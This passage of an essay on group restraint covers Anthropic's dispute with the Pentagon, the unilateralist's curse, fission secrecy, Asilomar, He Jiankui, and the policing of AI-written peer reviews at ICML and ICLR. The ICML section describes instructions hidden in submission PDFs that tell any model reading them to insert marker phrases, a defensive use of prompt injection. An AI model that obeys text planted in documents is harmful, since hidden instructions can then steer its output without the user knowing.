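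Palantir, a data-analysis company, took over as a leading contractor. It operates the Maven Smart System, now the Pentagon's main platform for organising intelligence, according to MyJoyOnline's *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*, which carries an October 2026 BBC report. TVN24's *Problemy Pentagonu z AI*, a Polish account of the same report, describes analysts using the system to go through satellite and drone images, with language models helping to identify potential targets.

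Other suppliers therefore fully replaced Google, and the project grew well beyond what Google had worked on. Google's departure probably caused little delay, since the company kept working until its contract ended and the Pentagon had months to find replacements.

The protest did change what Google did. Employees with rare skills were much harder for Google to replace than Google was for the Pentagon, so they had more power over Google than Google had over the Pentagon. But in February 2025, Google removed its pledge on weapons and surveillance, less than seven years after making it. Google executives Demis Hassabis and James Manyika wrote that there was a global competition for AI leadership and that democracies should lead. Their argument is close to the weapons scientist's excuse, with the added claim that a rival's work would do more harm. Google is now one of the companies with Pentagon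 contracts for AI.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon began with a narrower refusal. The US government had used the company's Claude models since 2024, including for classified work, and Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) reports that a contract signed in July 2025 was worth $200 million. In January 2026 the Pentagon asked for permission to use Claude for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic was willing to keep supplying the military but would not let it use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons.

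Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* quotes Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell as saying that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he noted was illegal, or in weapons that operate without human involvement. If so, the dispute was largely about whether a supplier may set its own limits. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, later gave a broader account of what Anthropic refused. In a CNBC interview quoted in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), he complained that the company's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development.

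#### What the government did

In February, Anthropic gave up an unconditional promise to pause development if its safeguards fell short. On 27 February, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label the government normally applies to firms with ties to foreign adversaries. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) notes that the government also banned defence contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, including business unrelated to the military.

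A company that refuses a contract normally loses only the contract. Here the government also penalized Anthropic, so an outside authority was punishing restraint rather than defection. Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* reports that Anthropic claims to have lost billions of dollars in business, though no court has confirmed the figure. The penalty did not ruin the company, which raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares in November.

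#### Who replaced Anthropic, and on what terms

On the night of Hegseth's declaration, OpenAI announced an agreement to supply its models for the Pentagon's classified systems. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the agreement prohibited domestic mass surveillance and required human responsibility for the use of force. The wording OpenAI published allowed use for all lawful purposes and barred its models from directing autonomous weapons where law or Pentagon policy requires human control. After criticism, OpenAI added more explicit wording against surveillance of Americans. Elon Musk's xAI had reportedly already accepted the "all lawful purposes" standard, and Google also signed a contract.

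Moving the work took longer than Hegseth's six-month deadline. On 10 September Michael said about 90% of classified work had moved to other models and Maven had switched months earlier, as Vincent (2026) reports in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*. The BBC's sources contradicted him about Maven, saying the military was still using Claude there in late September or early October, and also in operations against Iran. On 5 October, just over seven months after the order, an official said the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's products.

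The Pentagon kept using Claude while it prepared the replacements, so it had AI throughout the seven months. A refusal interrupts the work only if the supplier can withdraw what it has already provided, or if the buyer needs something new.

Other models fully replaced Claude for ordinary military work. Michael said that users of Maven liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found xAI's Grok much faster, though he had an obvious interest in saying so. For the two uses that Anthropic refused, the replacement came on different terms, so its effect is harder to judge. If OpenAI's limits work as well as Anthropic's would have, the Pentagon gained little freedom by switching to it. If they mostly restate existing law, the Pentagon can do whatever the law and its own policies permit, now or later. It has the same freedom with a supplier that asked for no limits, and it can choose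 among suppliers. No public evidence shows that it has used any of the new models for either purpose, so neither r nor H′ can be estimated for the uses that mattered most to Anthropic.

#### The court cases

The government had relied on two laws, and Anthropic challenged them in separate courts. In August, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled for the company on the first, which concerns the risk that an adversary could compromise a military system. She also found that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for speaking out. In her order, she called the government's record of its reasons "slim".

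On 25 September the appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld the designation under the second law by two votes to one. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that this law covers the risk that "any person" might manipulate a system, and that the majority did not require hostile intent. The majority thought that the way Anthropic trains Claude could constrain military operations. It also held that the government had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of the company's public advocacy.

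Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the evidence included one occasion when Claude refused to answer questions from researchers at one agency, and Anthropic's objection that a possible operation would break its terms of use. The dissenting judge thought the second law also required malicious intent.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thought a rehearing was likely because the full court had reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018. As of 20 November, the California injunction and the Washington ruling both stood, and the Pentagon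 could still exclude Anthropic from its contracts.

#### The example to other companies

Anthropic's refusal may have encouraged OpenAI to ask for limits, or at least to advertise the ones it had. The penalty has the opposite effect. Seventeen former national security officials told the appeals court that companies cannot keep their safety commitments if any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes can lead to a designation, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. A company that fears designation is more likely to accept work that another has refused, which raises r.

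The Pentagon has also made itself less dependent on any one supplier. Michael called its earlier reliance on a single model a mistake and said the first priority was to have several. Competing models are already installed on classified systems, so replacing the next company that refuses would probably take much less than seven months.

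## How much harm a single defector can do

The harm a single defector can do depends on how individual acts combine. One cheat barely harms the profession of 100, but one racer in the two-player AI race can cause disaster for both sides.

Economists used to assume that a shared good is the sum of everyone's contributions. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, considered two other rules for combining contributions. Under the weakest-link rule, the group gets only as much as its smallest contributor provides, as when each person is responsible for one link of a chain. Under the best-shot rule, only the largest contribution counts, as when many people look for a cure and one success is enough.

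Suppose that full restraint by all 100 members is worth 10 to each of them, before the 3 that each gives up. The three rules then give these benefits:

| Rule | All 100 hold back | 99 hold back | 1 holds back |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Contributions add up | 10 | 9.9 | 0.1 |
| Weakest link | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Best shot | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Keeping a secret follows the weakest-link rule, because a single member can reveal it. Reporting a cheat often follows the best-shot rule, because the authorities may need only one report.

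A defector does the most damage under the weakest-link rule, but he also has the least reason to defect. If the other 99 hold back, a member who defects saves 3 and loses 10, so the profession is in an assurance game and needs no penalties. Hirshleifer showed that communities fall short of what they need by less under this rule than when contributions add up, and by more under the best-shot rule, where everyone would like to leave the job to somebody else. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) found the same pattern among subjects who moved one after another. Hirshleifer also used his result to explain why people are so unselfish in disasters, when everyone's survival may depend on each person doing his duty.

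Small doubts about each member can still end restraint in a large group. In the example, a member should hold back only if he thinks there is at least a 30% chance that all 99 others will. If each of them has a 99% chance of holding back, and they decide independently, the chance that all of them do is 37%. If each has a 98% chance, it falls to 14%, and he does better by defecting.

Hirshleifer's result also assumes that everyone wants the shared good, so it does not apply to someone who sincerely believes the group is making a mistake.

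### The unilateralist's curse

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, imagine scientists who accidentally create an airborne form of HIV while working on a vaccine. Most of them think publishing the discovery is too dangerous. One thinks publication could help people develop defences, so he mentions the discovery at a conference, and soon everyone knows. The decision therefore falls to whoever in the group is most optimistic about publishing.

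In their model, each of N actors estimates an act's value to the common good. The estimate equals the true value plus a random error, and an actor goes ahead if the estimate is positive. If the act is harmful and each actor independently has a probability p of judging it worthwhile, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − (1 − p)^N. The same formula gives the chance that someone replaces a refuser.

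| Number of actors | p = 1% | p = 5% | p = 16% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1% | 5% | 16% |
| 5 | 5% | 23% | 58% |
| 20 | 18% | 64% | 97% |
| 100 | 63% | 99.4% | Over 99.9% |

The last column matches an example in the paper, where errors follow a bell curve and the harm from the act equals the size of a typical error. Nobody in the model is selfish or biased towards acting. As the group grows, the average estimate gets more accurate, but the highest estimate, which determines whether anyone acts, gets further from the truth.

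To keep the group's risk at 5%, each of 20 actors could be wrong only about 0.26% of the time. In practice, the danger grows more slowly than in the table because errors are not independent. Scientists in the same field read the same papers and talk to one another, so they often make the same mistakes. If all 20 always agreed, the risk would stay at 5%.

Bostrom and colleagues propose that people in this position should make themselves less likely to act alone, and describe several ways of doing so:

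- They can share their evidence and reasoning before anyone decides. This is difficult if they don't know who the others are, or if sharing the information is itself the danger.
- Each can assume that his own estimate is the highest and correct for it, as a sensible bidder at an auction bids less than he thinks the item is worth. In one version of the model, an actor in a group of four should go ahead only if his estimate is at least one standard deviation above zero.
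- They can leave the decision to the group, even if they still disagree with it. They might follow existing rules, hold a majority vote, or imagine how such a vote would go. Even letting the tallest person decide would remove the bias towards action.

In the model, voting cuts the chance of a harmful act from 58% to about 3% when five actors each have a 16% chance of error. But a vote restrains only those who accept its result. Bostrom and colleagues consider five countries that could each cool the planet by spraying particles into the atmosphere. Four agree to follow a majority vote, and the fifth wants to vote but will go ahead whatever the result. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that excluding the fifth country may be fair and could also encourage countries to accept the result, but exclusion would not stop that country from spraying.

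One objection to deference is that it also blocks good acts. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how hopeless the American position in Vietnam was, although most people with access to them presumably thought he shouldn't leak them. Suppose an act is good, but each of five people has a 30% chance of recognizing this. There is an 83% chance that someone does it if they act separately, but a 16% chance if they decide by majority vote.

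Bostrom and colleagues concede that unilateral action may have done more good than harm in the past, and the forum post *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* builds on this concession. But Bostrom and colleagues also suggest that people may remember the successes better than the failures. Alternatively, earlier scholars may have deferred too much to authority, and the curse may have partly corrected that bias. Scientists now win prizes for being original and first, so there is less of that bias to correct.

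The best policy therefore depends on which mistake people can undo. A group that wrongly waits can usually change its mind later, but it can't take back a published secret. This favours deference in cases like the HIV example, but not in Ellsberg's, because more people would have died in the war during a delay.

### Fission secrecy in 1939 and 1940

Nuclear physicists faced this problem in 1939. Several groups realised that if a splitting uranium nucleus releases more than one neutron, those neutrons could split other nuclei and start a chain reaction. Leo Szilard, an unemployed Hungarian refugee in New York, tried to persuade them all to keep their results from Nazi Germany (Weart, 1976, *Scientists with a secret*).

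#### Who agreed

Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, first answered Szilard's proposal with "Nuts!" He thought publication was basic to scientific morality. But in March 1939, after his group had found that fission releases neutrons, he discussed the question with Szilard and Edward Teller and agreed to follow the majority. The group asked the journal *Physical Review* to delay its papers. Fermi did what Bostrom and colleagues recommend when he deferred to a vote he had lost.

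Under Szilard's plan, physicists would send papers to journals as usual, so they could later prove who had been first. The journals would delay printing, and cooperating laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. The British physicists Patrick Blackett and John Cockcroft supported the plan, as did a group studying fission in Washington. Niels Bohr went along with it, though he doubted it could work. The editor of *Physical Review*, which handled nearly all important American physics papers, also joined.

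#### Why Joliot refused

Frédéric Joliot's team in Paris had already published its own finding that fission releases neutrons. In early April it received a request to hold back further results and refused. Weart gives several reasons:

- Joliot believed in open science and had little sympathy with secrecy.
- The team doubted that everyone would keep to such an agreement, particularly as it seemed to come from only two refugees on the fringe of the Columbia group.
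- If others published first, the team might lose the money it needed to develop nuclear power, which seemed much closer than a bomb.
- Copies sent to laboratories in four countries would probably reach Germany anyway.

An American news service made things worse by wrongly reporting that the Washington group had already made the French discovery, so the secret seemed to be out. Smyth, in *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the official American account of 1945, instead blames a letter in *Physical Review*, sent in before all the Americans had joined the agreement. In both accounts, Joliot thought others were already publishing. He was at least partly a conditional cooperator who lacked assurance that others would hold back, and a letter from Fermi or Bohr might have changed his mind.

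#### What the refusal cost

On 22 April, Joliot's team published an estimate that each fission releases three or four neutrons. The true figure is about 2.5, but the paper convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was possible. According to Weart, it prompted a British physicist and two groups of German scientists to alert their governments, and it may have helped start Soviet research.

Joliot's refusal also ended restraint among those who had agreed to it. Szilard wanted the Americans to keep withholding their results, arguing that Joliot would have to join them because they could read his results and he could not read theirs. But George Pegram, the Columbia physicist whom the group had asked to decide, concluded that secrecy was hopeless, and Columbia published too.

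The loss was limited because a bomb required many discoveries. By the summer of 1939, physicists had published the number of neutrons released by fission and the kind of uranium that splits most easily. They did not yet know which materials would make a reactor work, that a reactor could produce plutonium, or how much uranium a bomb needed. They could still keep each of these discoveries secret when they made it.

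#### How censorship succeeded in 1940

Szilard first restricted his own work, asking *Physical Review* in February 1940 to delay his paper on how to build a reactor. That spring, Fermi and a student found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which made it suitable for slowing neutrons down in a reactor. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him to keep the measurement secret. But this time Pegram took Szilard's side, and Fermi did not publish.

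In June, two physicists in Berkeley published the first step towards making plutonium because they had not seen the work's connection with fission. The breach strengthened the norm. Physicists as far away as Britain protested, and Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin was already writing to journal editors to propose that they send him sensitive papers, so that a committee could decide whether to publish them. Smyth calls the arrangement "purely voluntary" and reports complete cooperation.

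Several things had changed since Szilard's first attempt. German troops were overrunning France, and Ernest Lawrence, who would have opposed censorship six months earlier, now thought scientists were "essentially on a war basis". This fits Hirshleifer's view of disasters. Breit also spoke for a committee of the National Research Council, while Szilard had spoken mostly for himself. The plan depended on a few editors instead of every physicist, so far fewer people could break the silence by mistake.

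Breit also made withholding papers less of a sacrifice for physicists by promising to publish them eventually, with the original dates and an acknowledgement of the physicists' public spirit. In March 1946, the editor of *Physical Review* sent a group of withheld papers for publication, as APS News (2024) reports.

The effect of this secrecy is less clear. Weart suggests that the carbon result could have changed the course of the war, because German scientists wrongly rejected carbon and spent the war short of the alternative, heavy water. *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations* (Park, Herzele and Koeth, 2024) argues that the rejection was reasonable. The best German graphite contained impurities equivalent to 6.6 parts per million of boron, which absorbs neutrons strongly. By the paper's corrected figures, the graphites Fermi considered contained between 1.4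 and 3.4. The Americans had an unusually pure raw material, and German imports of American petroleum coke had stopped in January 1940. Fermi's figure might have encouraged the Germans to look for purer graphite, but they would still have needed a source of it.

The lack of publications also alerted the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov, who noticed that American, British and German journals no longer mentioned fission and correctly inferred that scientists in those countries were working on it in secret. In April 1942 he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet programme. *Stalin, Fuchs and the Soviet Bombs* (Pais, 1990) quotes a participant in that programme who thought the letter might have played some role in starting it.

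### The recombinant DNA pause

By 1974 biologists had learned to join DNA from different organisms, and some feared that an altered microbe could escape from a laboratory and spread disease. The biochemist Paul Berg met seven colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that April. In July they published a letter in *Science* that asked researchers everywhere to stop until an international conference had assessed the risks.

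Many scientists protested, but the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes the pause as "universally observed". About 150 people met at Asilomar, California, in February 1975 and agreed, over the objections of some prominent participants, that research could resume under strict guidelines. Bostrom and colleagues cite the episode as an example of their remedy, which is to create a new way for the group to decide.

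Complying with the pause was a much smaller sacrifice than complying with fission secrecy. A biologist who complied expected to lose a few months, because scientists would soon reconsider the rule at a conference, and his competitors were waiting too. Few laboratories had mastered the technique, so there were fewer possible defectors and they were easier to watch. The researchers were also protecting themselves, since an accident would probably infect the laboratory's own staff first.

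The rules that came out of the meeting lasted much longer. Cobb (2025), in *Money and murder*, notes that the safety protocols remain in force in the United States and have influenced regulations worldwide. They also had help from outside the profession when the National Institutes of Health, which funds much American biology, turned them into official guidelines. The pause did not prevent the technology's benefits either. Cobb (2025), in *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will*, points out that engineered microbes now make insulin and many other drugs. The case therefore gives little support to the fear that deference blocks progress, at least when the group sets a date for reconsidering.

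#### The secret Soviet programme

The biologists agreed on how to prevent accidents, but they did not discuss deliberate harm. Jacobsen (2026), in *Read an excerpt from Annie Jacobsen's Biological War*, quotes Berg as saying the meeting focused on science and left out biological warfare. David Baltimore, another participant, later said they had "somewhat naively" believed every country was keeping to a treaty against biological weapons. The newsletter *spineless again*, from the campaign group Biosafety Now, quotes the historian Susan Wright, a member of the group, who argues that the organisers had to exclude military uses. In her view, the conference's purpose was to support the National Institutes of Health's earlier decision to develop voluntary safety controls.

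The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 but secretly built a huge biological weapons programme. The Federation of American Scientists' book review *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* describes years of work on a viral "chimera" that would combine genetic material from different organisms. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The government blamed contaminated meat and admitted the truth only in 1992.

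The secret Soviet biological weapons programme shows how little a research community's agreement can do to restrain a state. A biologist who broke the Asilomar rules could lose his grant and his reputation, but the Soviet government paid its weapons scientists and hid their work. The programme did not breach the 1974 pause, which concerned accidents and lasted only a few months. Because it was secret, it gave Western biologists no reason to think that others had abandoned restraint, and the safety norm among civilian scientists remained intact while the danger grew for years.

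An agreement that succeeds against one danger can leave people with too little concern about another. If the organisers had put weapons on the agenda, they would probably not have stopped the programme, but they might have made biologists less confident in a treaty that had no system of inspection.

### He Jiankui and edited babies

Editing the DNA of a human embryo changes nearly every cell of the person who develops from it, and that person's children can inherit the change. In 2015, the organisers of an international summit declared that it would be irresponsible to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo until researchers had resolved the safety questions and society broadly agreed. Many countries prohibited starting such a pregnancy, and Chinese guidelines had done so since 2003, but no worldwide treaty did.

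In November 2018 the Chinese biophysicist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls from embryos he had edited. He had tried to disable a gene called CCR5, which most strains of HIV use to enter cells. The girls' father had HIV, but doctors could already safely prevent him from passing it on at conception. He Jiankui said he wanted to protect children from the disease, and he also hoped to be remembered as a pioneer. He had worked in secret, and Chinese investigators later found that he had forged an ethics approval.

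Several American scientists knew of He Jiankui's intentions. Some advised him against it, but none raised a public alarm. This is the best-shot problem, since a single warning might have been enough and each scientist could leave it to someone else. Each could also assume that He Jiankui would listen to advice. The norm against editing embryos was much stronger than any norm about reporting a colleague who planned to do it.

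#### What happened to him and to the norm

Scientists around the world, including more than 100 in China, condemned the experiment. He Jiankui's university dismissed him, and in December 2019 a court in Shenzhen sentenced him to three years in prison and a fine of 3 million yuan, about $430,000. Two colleagues received lighter sentences. The court also confirmed that a third gene-edited child had been born.

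The harm to the children may be permanent, and punishing He cannot undo it. The edits did not reproduce the natural mutation that protects some people from HIV, and nobody knows how they will affect the girls' health. But the number of children affected remained at three, which is small compared with what the technique makes possible.

If 1,000 laboratories had the skills to copy him, and each independently had a 0.1% chance of doing so in a given year, there would be a 63% chance of at least one new case in any given year and less than a 0.1% chance of none in seven years. Yet by the end of 2025, nobody else had publicly claimed the birth of an edited child. Someone may have succeeded in secret. If not, either far fewer laboratories had the skills, or those that did were far less willing to use them than these figures assume.

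The norm seems to have survived for several reasons. Few scientists had been holding back only as long as everyone else in the world did, so He Jiankui's experiment did not set off a cascade of defections. The reaction also showed scientists that their colleagues strongly disapproved, which they could previously only have guessed. In 2019, 18 scientists and ethicists, including Paul Berg, called in *Nature* for a worldwide moratorium. When the Russian biologist Denis Rebrikov announced plans to edit embryos that year, Russia's health ministry said it was too early, and he is not known to have started a pregnancy. China made it a crime to implant an edited embryo from 2021.

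Fission secrecy also recovered from a breach, but for a different reason. Joliot's paper revealed one secret for good, and restraint became useful again only because other secrets remained. He Jiankui's experiment left every other embryo unedited, so the next scientist's restraint was as useful as before. Both the disclosure and the edits were irreversible, but their effect on each norm depended on how others responded.

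Prison sentences and new laws soon followed other scientists' disapproval of He Jiankui. Both would deter even a scientist who did not care what colleagues thought, so the case does not show that disapproval alone was enough.

#### Companies since 2025

A harder test began in 2025, when several American start-ups openly expressed interest in editing embryos. They included Manhattan Genomics, Bootstrap Bio and Preventive, whose founder announced in October that he had raised about $30 million. Preventive's backers included OpenAI's Sam Altman and Coinbase's Brian Armstrong. The companies argued that editing could prevent serious inherited diseases. Preventive said it would first study whether the technique could be made safe, and would publish its findings.

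Laboratory research of this kind does not break the norm against starting a pregnancy, and by the end of 2025 none of the three had announced one. But the three rejected the view of many specialists that nobody should be preparing for such a pregnancy. In May 2025, three international bodies representing researchers and companies in cell and gene therapy had called for a ten-year moratorium on heritable editing.

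These companies work openly, with investors and like-minded recruits, so they depend less than He Jiankui did on other scientists' approval. They often argue that somebody will do this anyway and that careful companies should do it first, which is close to the weapons scientist's excuse.

American law still blocks them, because Congress has barred the Food and Drug Administration since 2015 from considering trials that involve edited embryos. But the *Wall Street Journal* reported in November 2025 that Preventive had considered working in countries that allow embryo editing, including the United Arab Emirates. Bostrom and colleagues anticipated that if everyone defers to national law, the country most favourable to an act will decide whether it happens, since only one of nearly 200 countries has to allow it.

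## Detecting and punishing hidden AI use in peer review and chess

In the profession of 100, a fine deters a hidden violator if the chance of detection times the fine exceeds the 2.9 that he gains by defecting. More generally, if breaking a rule gains him g, others detect the violation with probability q, and they then impose a penalty F, he does better to keep the rule when

qF > g.

Real communities sometimes punish innocent people by mistake. If a member who keeps the rule is still penalized with probability f, he loses fF on average, and the condition becomes (q − f)F > g. The table applies this condition to a gain of 2.9.

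| Chance of catching a violator | Chance of punishing an innocent member | Smallest penalty that deters | Average loss to an innocent member |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 0% | 29 | 0 |
| 10% | 3% | 41 | 1.2 |
| 50% | 3% | 6.2 | 0.2 |
| 98% | 3% | 3.1 | 0.1 |

False accusations raise the penalty needed to deter violations, because members who follow the rule can still be punished. Better detection lowers the penalty needed, and a lighter penalty does less harm to people punished by mistake. But deterrence depends on how likely potential violators think they are to be caught, which may be far from the actual probability.

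### ICML's two policies

Before ICML wrote its 2026 reviewing rules, its chairs surveyed reviewers from the previous year. *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for LLMs in reviews* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 40% of respondents strongly preferred to review under a complete ban on language models, while about 30% strongly preferred a policy that allowed them. As authors, about half would insist that their own papers be reviewed without language models. About 40% said they would be hampered, and might stop reviewing, if they could not use a model to help with writing.

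The chairs also asked reviewers who preferred to use models whether they would obey a ban. They concluded that non-compliance would be "non-negligible, but not rampant", but warned that people may give the answer that makes them look honest. The survey that tested the complete ban also received only 74 replies from 500 invitations.

ICML adopted two policies on AI use in reviewing because a single rule would have alienated a large part of the profession. Policy A banned AI models at every stage of reviewing, except for inadvertent use through tools such as search engines and spelling checkers. Under Policy B, reviewers could put a paper into a model that kept it confidential, ask about unfamiliar concepts, search for related work and polish their final text. They could not ask the model for a summary, a list of strengths and weaknesses, or questions for the authors.

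Authors chose whether to require Policy A for their papers, and reviewers stated which policy they preferred. ICML's written rules allowed the chairs to override a preference for Policy B, but the chairs never did this to anyone who strongly preferred that policy.

Everyone under the ban had agreed to it, though some may have done so reluctantly, because they sometimes had to accept Policy A to protect their own papers.

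ICML also had unusual power over its reviewers because it could threaten something most of them valued. A volunteer removed as a reviewer mainly loses unpaid work. But each paper's authors had to nominate one of themselves as a "reciprocal reviewer", and Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues warned in *What's New in ICML 2026 Peer Review* that reviewers who failed in their duties might have all their papers rejected.

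### The marked papers

The ICML chairs looked for AI-written reviews by hiding an instruction in the PDF of each submission, rather than by using software that guesses from a review's style whether a person wrote it. The instruction told any language model reading the file to include two particular phrases in its review. The chairs drew the two phrases for each paper at random from a list of 170,000, so the chance of drawing any given pair was below one in ten billion. If both phrases appeared in a review of that paper, a person checked it in case the reviewer had only mentioned finding the instruction.

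The method came from Rao, Kumar, Lakkaraju and Shah, who tested several kinds of hidden mark in *Detecting LLM-Generated Peer Reviews* (2025). One was an instruction to cite an invented paper, and on average 98.6% of the model-written reviews included the citation. In ICML's own tests shortly before its deadline, the method succeeded more than 80% of the time for most models.

The method's great advantage is that it rarely accuses innocent reviewers. Agarwal and colleagues calculated a probability of 0.0001 that it would wrongly flag even one review among all those written under the ban. A detector with the same probability of error (0.01%) on each review would wrongly flag about four in 40,000.

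The chairs deleted all 795 marked reviews that the 506 violators had written. Fifty-one of the violators, about 10%, had marks in more than half of their reviews. ICML removed these 51 from the reviewer pool and deleted all their reviews.

Only reciprocal reviewers faced the heavier penalty of having their papers rejected, which affected about 2% of all submissions. For the 108 violators who had no paper at stake, F was small no matter how high q was.

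Rejecting a paper also punishes co-authors who may have written their own reviews honestly. This is hard to defend as fair to individuals, but it gives co-authors a reason to watch one another, which most colleagues otherwise lack. Enforcement also harmed bystanders. Some papers lost a review and needed a new reviewer, and the chairs expected some reviewers whose papers they had rejected to stop replying.

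### Why 506 reviewers took the risk

The penalty should have been more than enough to deter anyone who expected to be caught. Suppose pasting in a model's review saves four hours, and losing a paper adds 100 hours of work in revision and resubmission. A 4% chance of being caught would then be enough. A reviewer who gave a marked file to a model and pasted in the result had perhaps an 80% chance of being caught, and a higher chance after doing it several times.

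The policy also included a warning that a breach could lead to the rejection of a reviewer's own papers, and the marking method was public for almost the whole review period. Most violators probably had not heard of the method or did not expect anyone to check. Some may have forgotten which policy they had accepted, although the chairs report that a number wrote to acknowledge the breach and take responsibility.

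The 497 rejections should make the next conference's reviewers more cautious, because they now know that breaking a ban can have consequences. ICML 2026 cannot show how strong this effect is, because there was no identical conference without penalties to compare it with, and nobody knows how many reviewers kept to the ban for fear of being penalized.

### What the 1% figure leaves out

The 795 reviews were about 1% of all ICML reviews, but that total includes reviews under Policy B, which allowed reviewers to use models. Calculating the rate at which reviewers broke the ban requires the number of reviews written under Policy A, which ICML's announcement does not give.

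Agarwal and colleagues say that the method is easy to circumvent and may catch only "the most egregious and careless uses", in which a reviewer feeds the file to a model and copies the output. A reviewer who discussed the paper with a model and then wrote the review himself also broke Policy A, but the method would probably not detect this.

These two unknowns greatly affect the estimated share of reviews under the ban that broke it. If 795 is 1% of the total, ICML received about 80,000 reviews. The table shows the share based on that total, under different assumptions.

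| Share of reviews under the ban | If ICML caught every violation | If it caught half | If it caught a tenth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 25% | 4% | 8% | 40% |
| 50% | 2% | 4% | 20% |
| 75% | 1.3% | 2.7% | 13% |

Nearly everyone may therefore have kept the norm, or a large minority may have ignored it. Either way, the case shows that reviewers cannot simply be trusted to follow a ban they volunteered for.

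It is also unclear how heavily each violator relied on models. The 506 reviewers averaged 1.6 marked reviews each, and ICML aimed to assign each reviewer five or six papers. Many may have used a model only when short of time, or may have used one more often without leaving a mark. The chairs did not judge their intentions or the quality of their reviews.

### Disclosure at ICLR

The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), another large AI conference, chose a different rule for 2026. Reviewers could use language models, but ICLR required them to disclose any use and held them responsible for whatever they posted.

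ICLR publishes its reviews, so outsiders could check them. In November 2025 Pangram, which sells software for detecting AI-written text, ran its detector on about 70,000 of them. Emi (2025) published the result in *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated*. The next day ICLR promised to penalize reviewers who posted false claims or invented references, including by rejecting their own papers.

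In its later retrospective, ICLR (2026) describes a milder approach to most model-written reviews. The conference ran two AI detectors on all 76,139 reviews, submitted by 18,054 reviewers. When both classified a review as entirely machine-written, ICLR told the area chair (the senior researcher overseeing that paper), who could consider this when judging the review's quality. Reviewers whom area chairs repeatedly flagged for poor reviews would be removed from the reviewer pool.

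The organisers had good reason to be lenient. They did not trust the detectors enough to punish people on that basis alone, and they did not want to penalise a reviewer whose judgements were sound and who had used a model only for help with writing. But this left the disclosure rule weakly enforced. A reviewer who hid his use of a model and posted a passable review risked almost nothing, while one who admitted to heavy use invited closer scrutiny. When disclosure is riskier than concealment, the people who disclose are mostly those with little to hide.

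### How far to trust the 21%

Detectors are good at telling wholly human reviews from wholly machine-written ones, but they have more trouble with reviews that a person wrote and a model polished. Saha, Juneja and colleagues (2026) measured this difference in *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable*.

They took 3,499 reviews from 2017 or earlier, before reviewers could have used modern language models, and had several models produce reviews of the same papers with varying amounts of human input. They then ran five detectors on the collection. The two commercial detectors did best:

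| Kind of review | Pangram classified as AI | GPTZero classified as AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Written by a person | 0% | 1% |
| Written by a person, polished by a model | 3.1% | 3.4% |
| Written entirely by a model | 98.3% | 95.8% |

The best of the free detectors found only 70% of the fully machine-written reviews, and wrongly flagged 4.6% of the polished ones.

A 3% error rate is too high for a conference that wants to punish reviewers. If every reviewer polished with a model, it could mean 2,250 false accusations across 75,000 reviews, and even a 0.1% rate would produce 75. ICLR's requirement that two detectors flag a review would reduce the rate from 3% to about 0.1% if their errors were independent, but detectors trained on similar material probably make many of the same errors.

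But errors of this size can't account for the 21%. If models wrote a share x of ICLR's reviews entirely, and reviewers polished all the others with a model, Pangram would flag 0.983x + 0.031(1 − x) of the total. Setting this equal to 0.21 gives an x of about 19%, only slightly lower than the published figure.

There are better reasons to doubt it. Saha and colleagues found that detectors flagged polished reviews much more often when the person had also uploaded the paper or had not told the model to leave the content unchanged. If polishing in practice set off the detector 10% of the time, the same calculation would give 12% instead of 19%. Some reviewers also supply their own main points and let a model write the rest, and Saha and colleagues think the 21% probably includes such reviews. These reviewers have done some of the work themselves, but they still break a disclosure rule if they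 don't report using a model.

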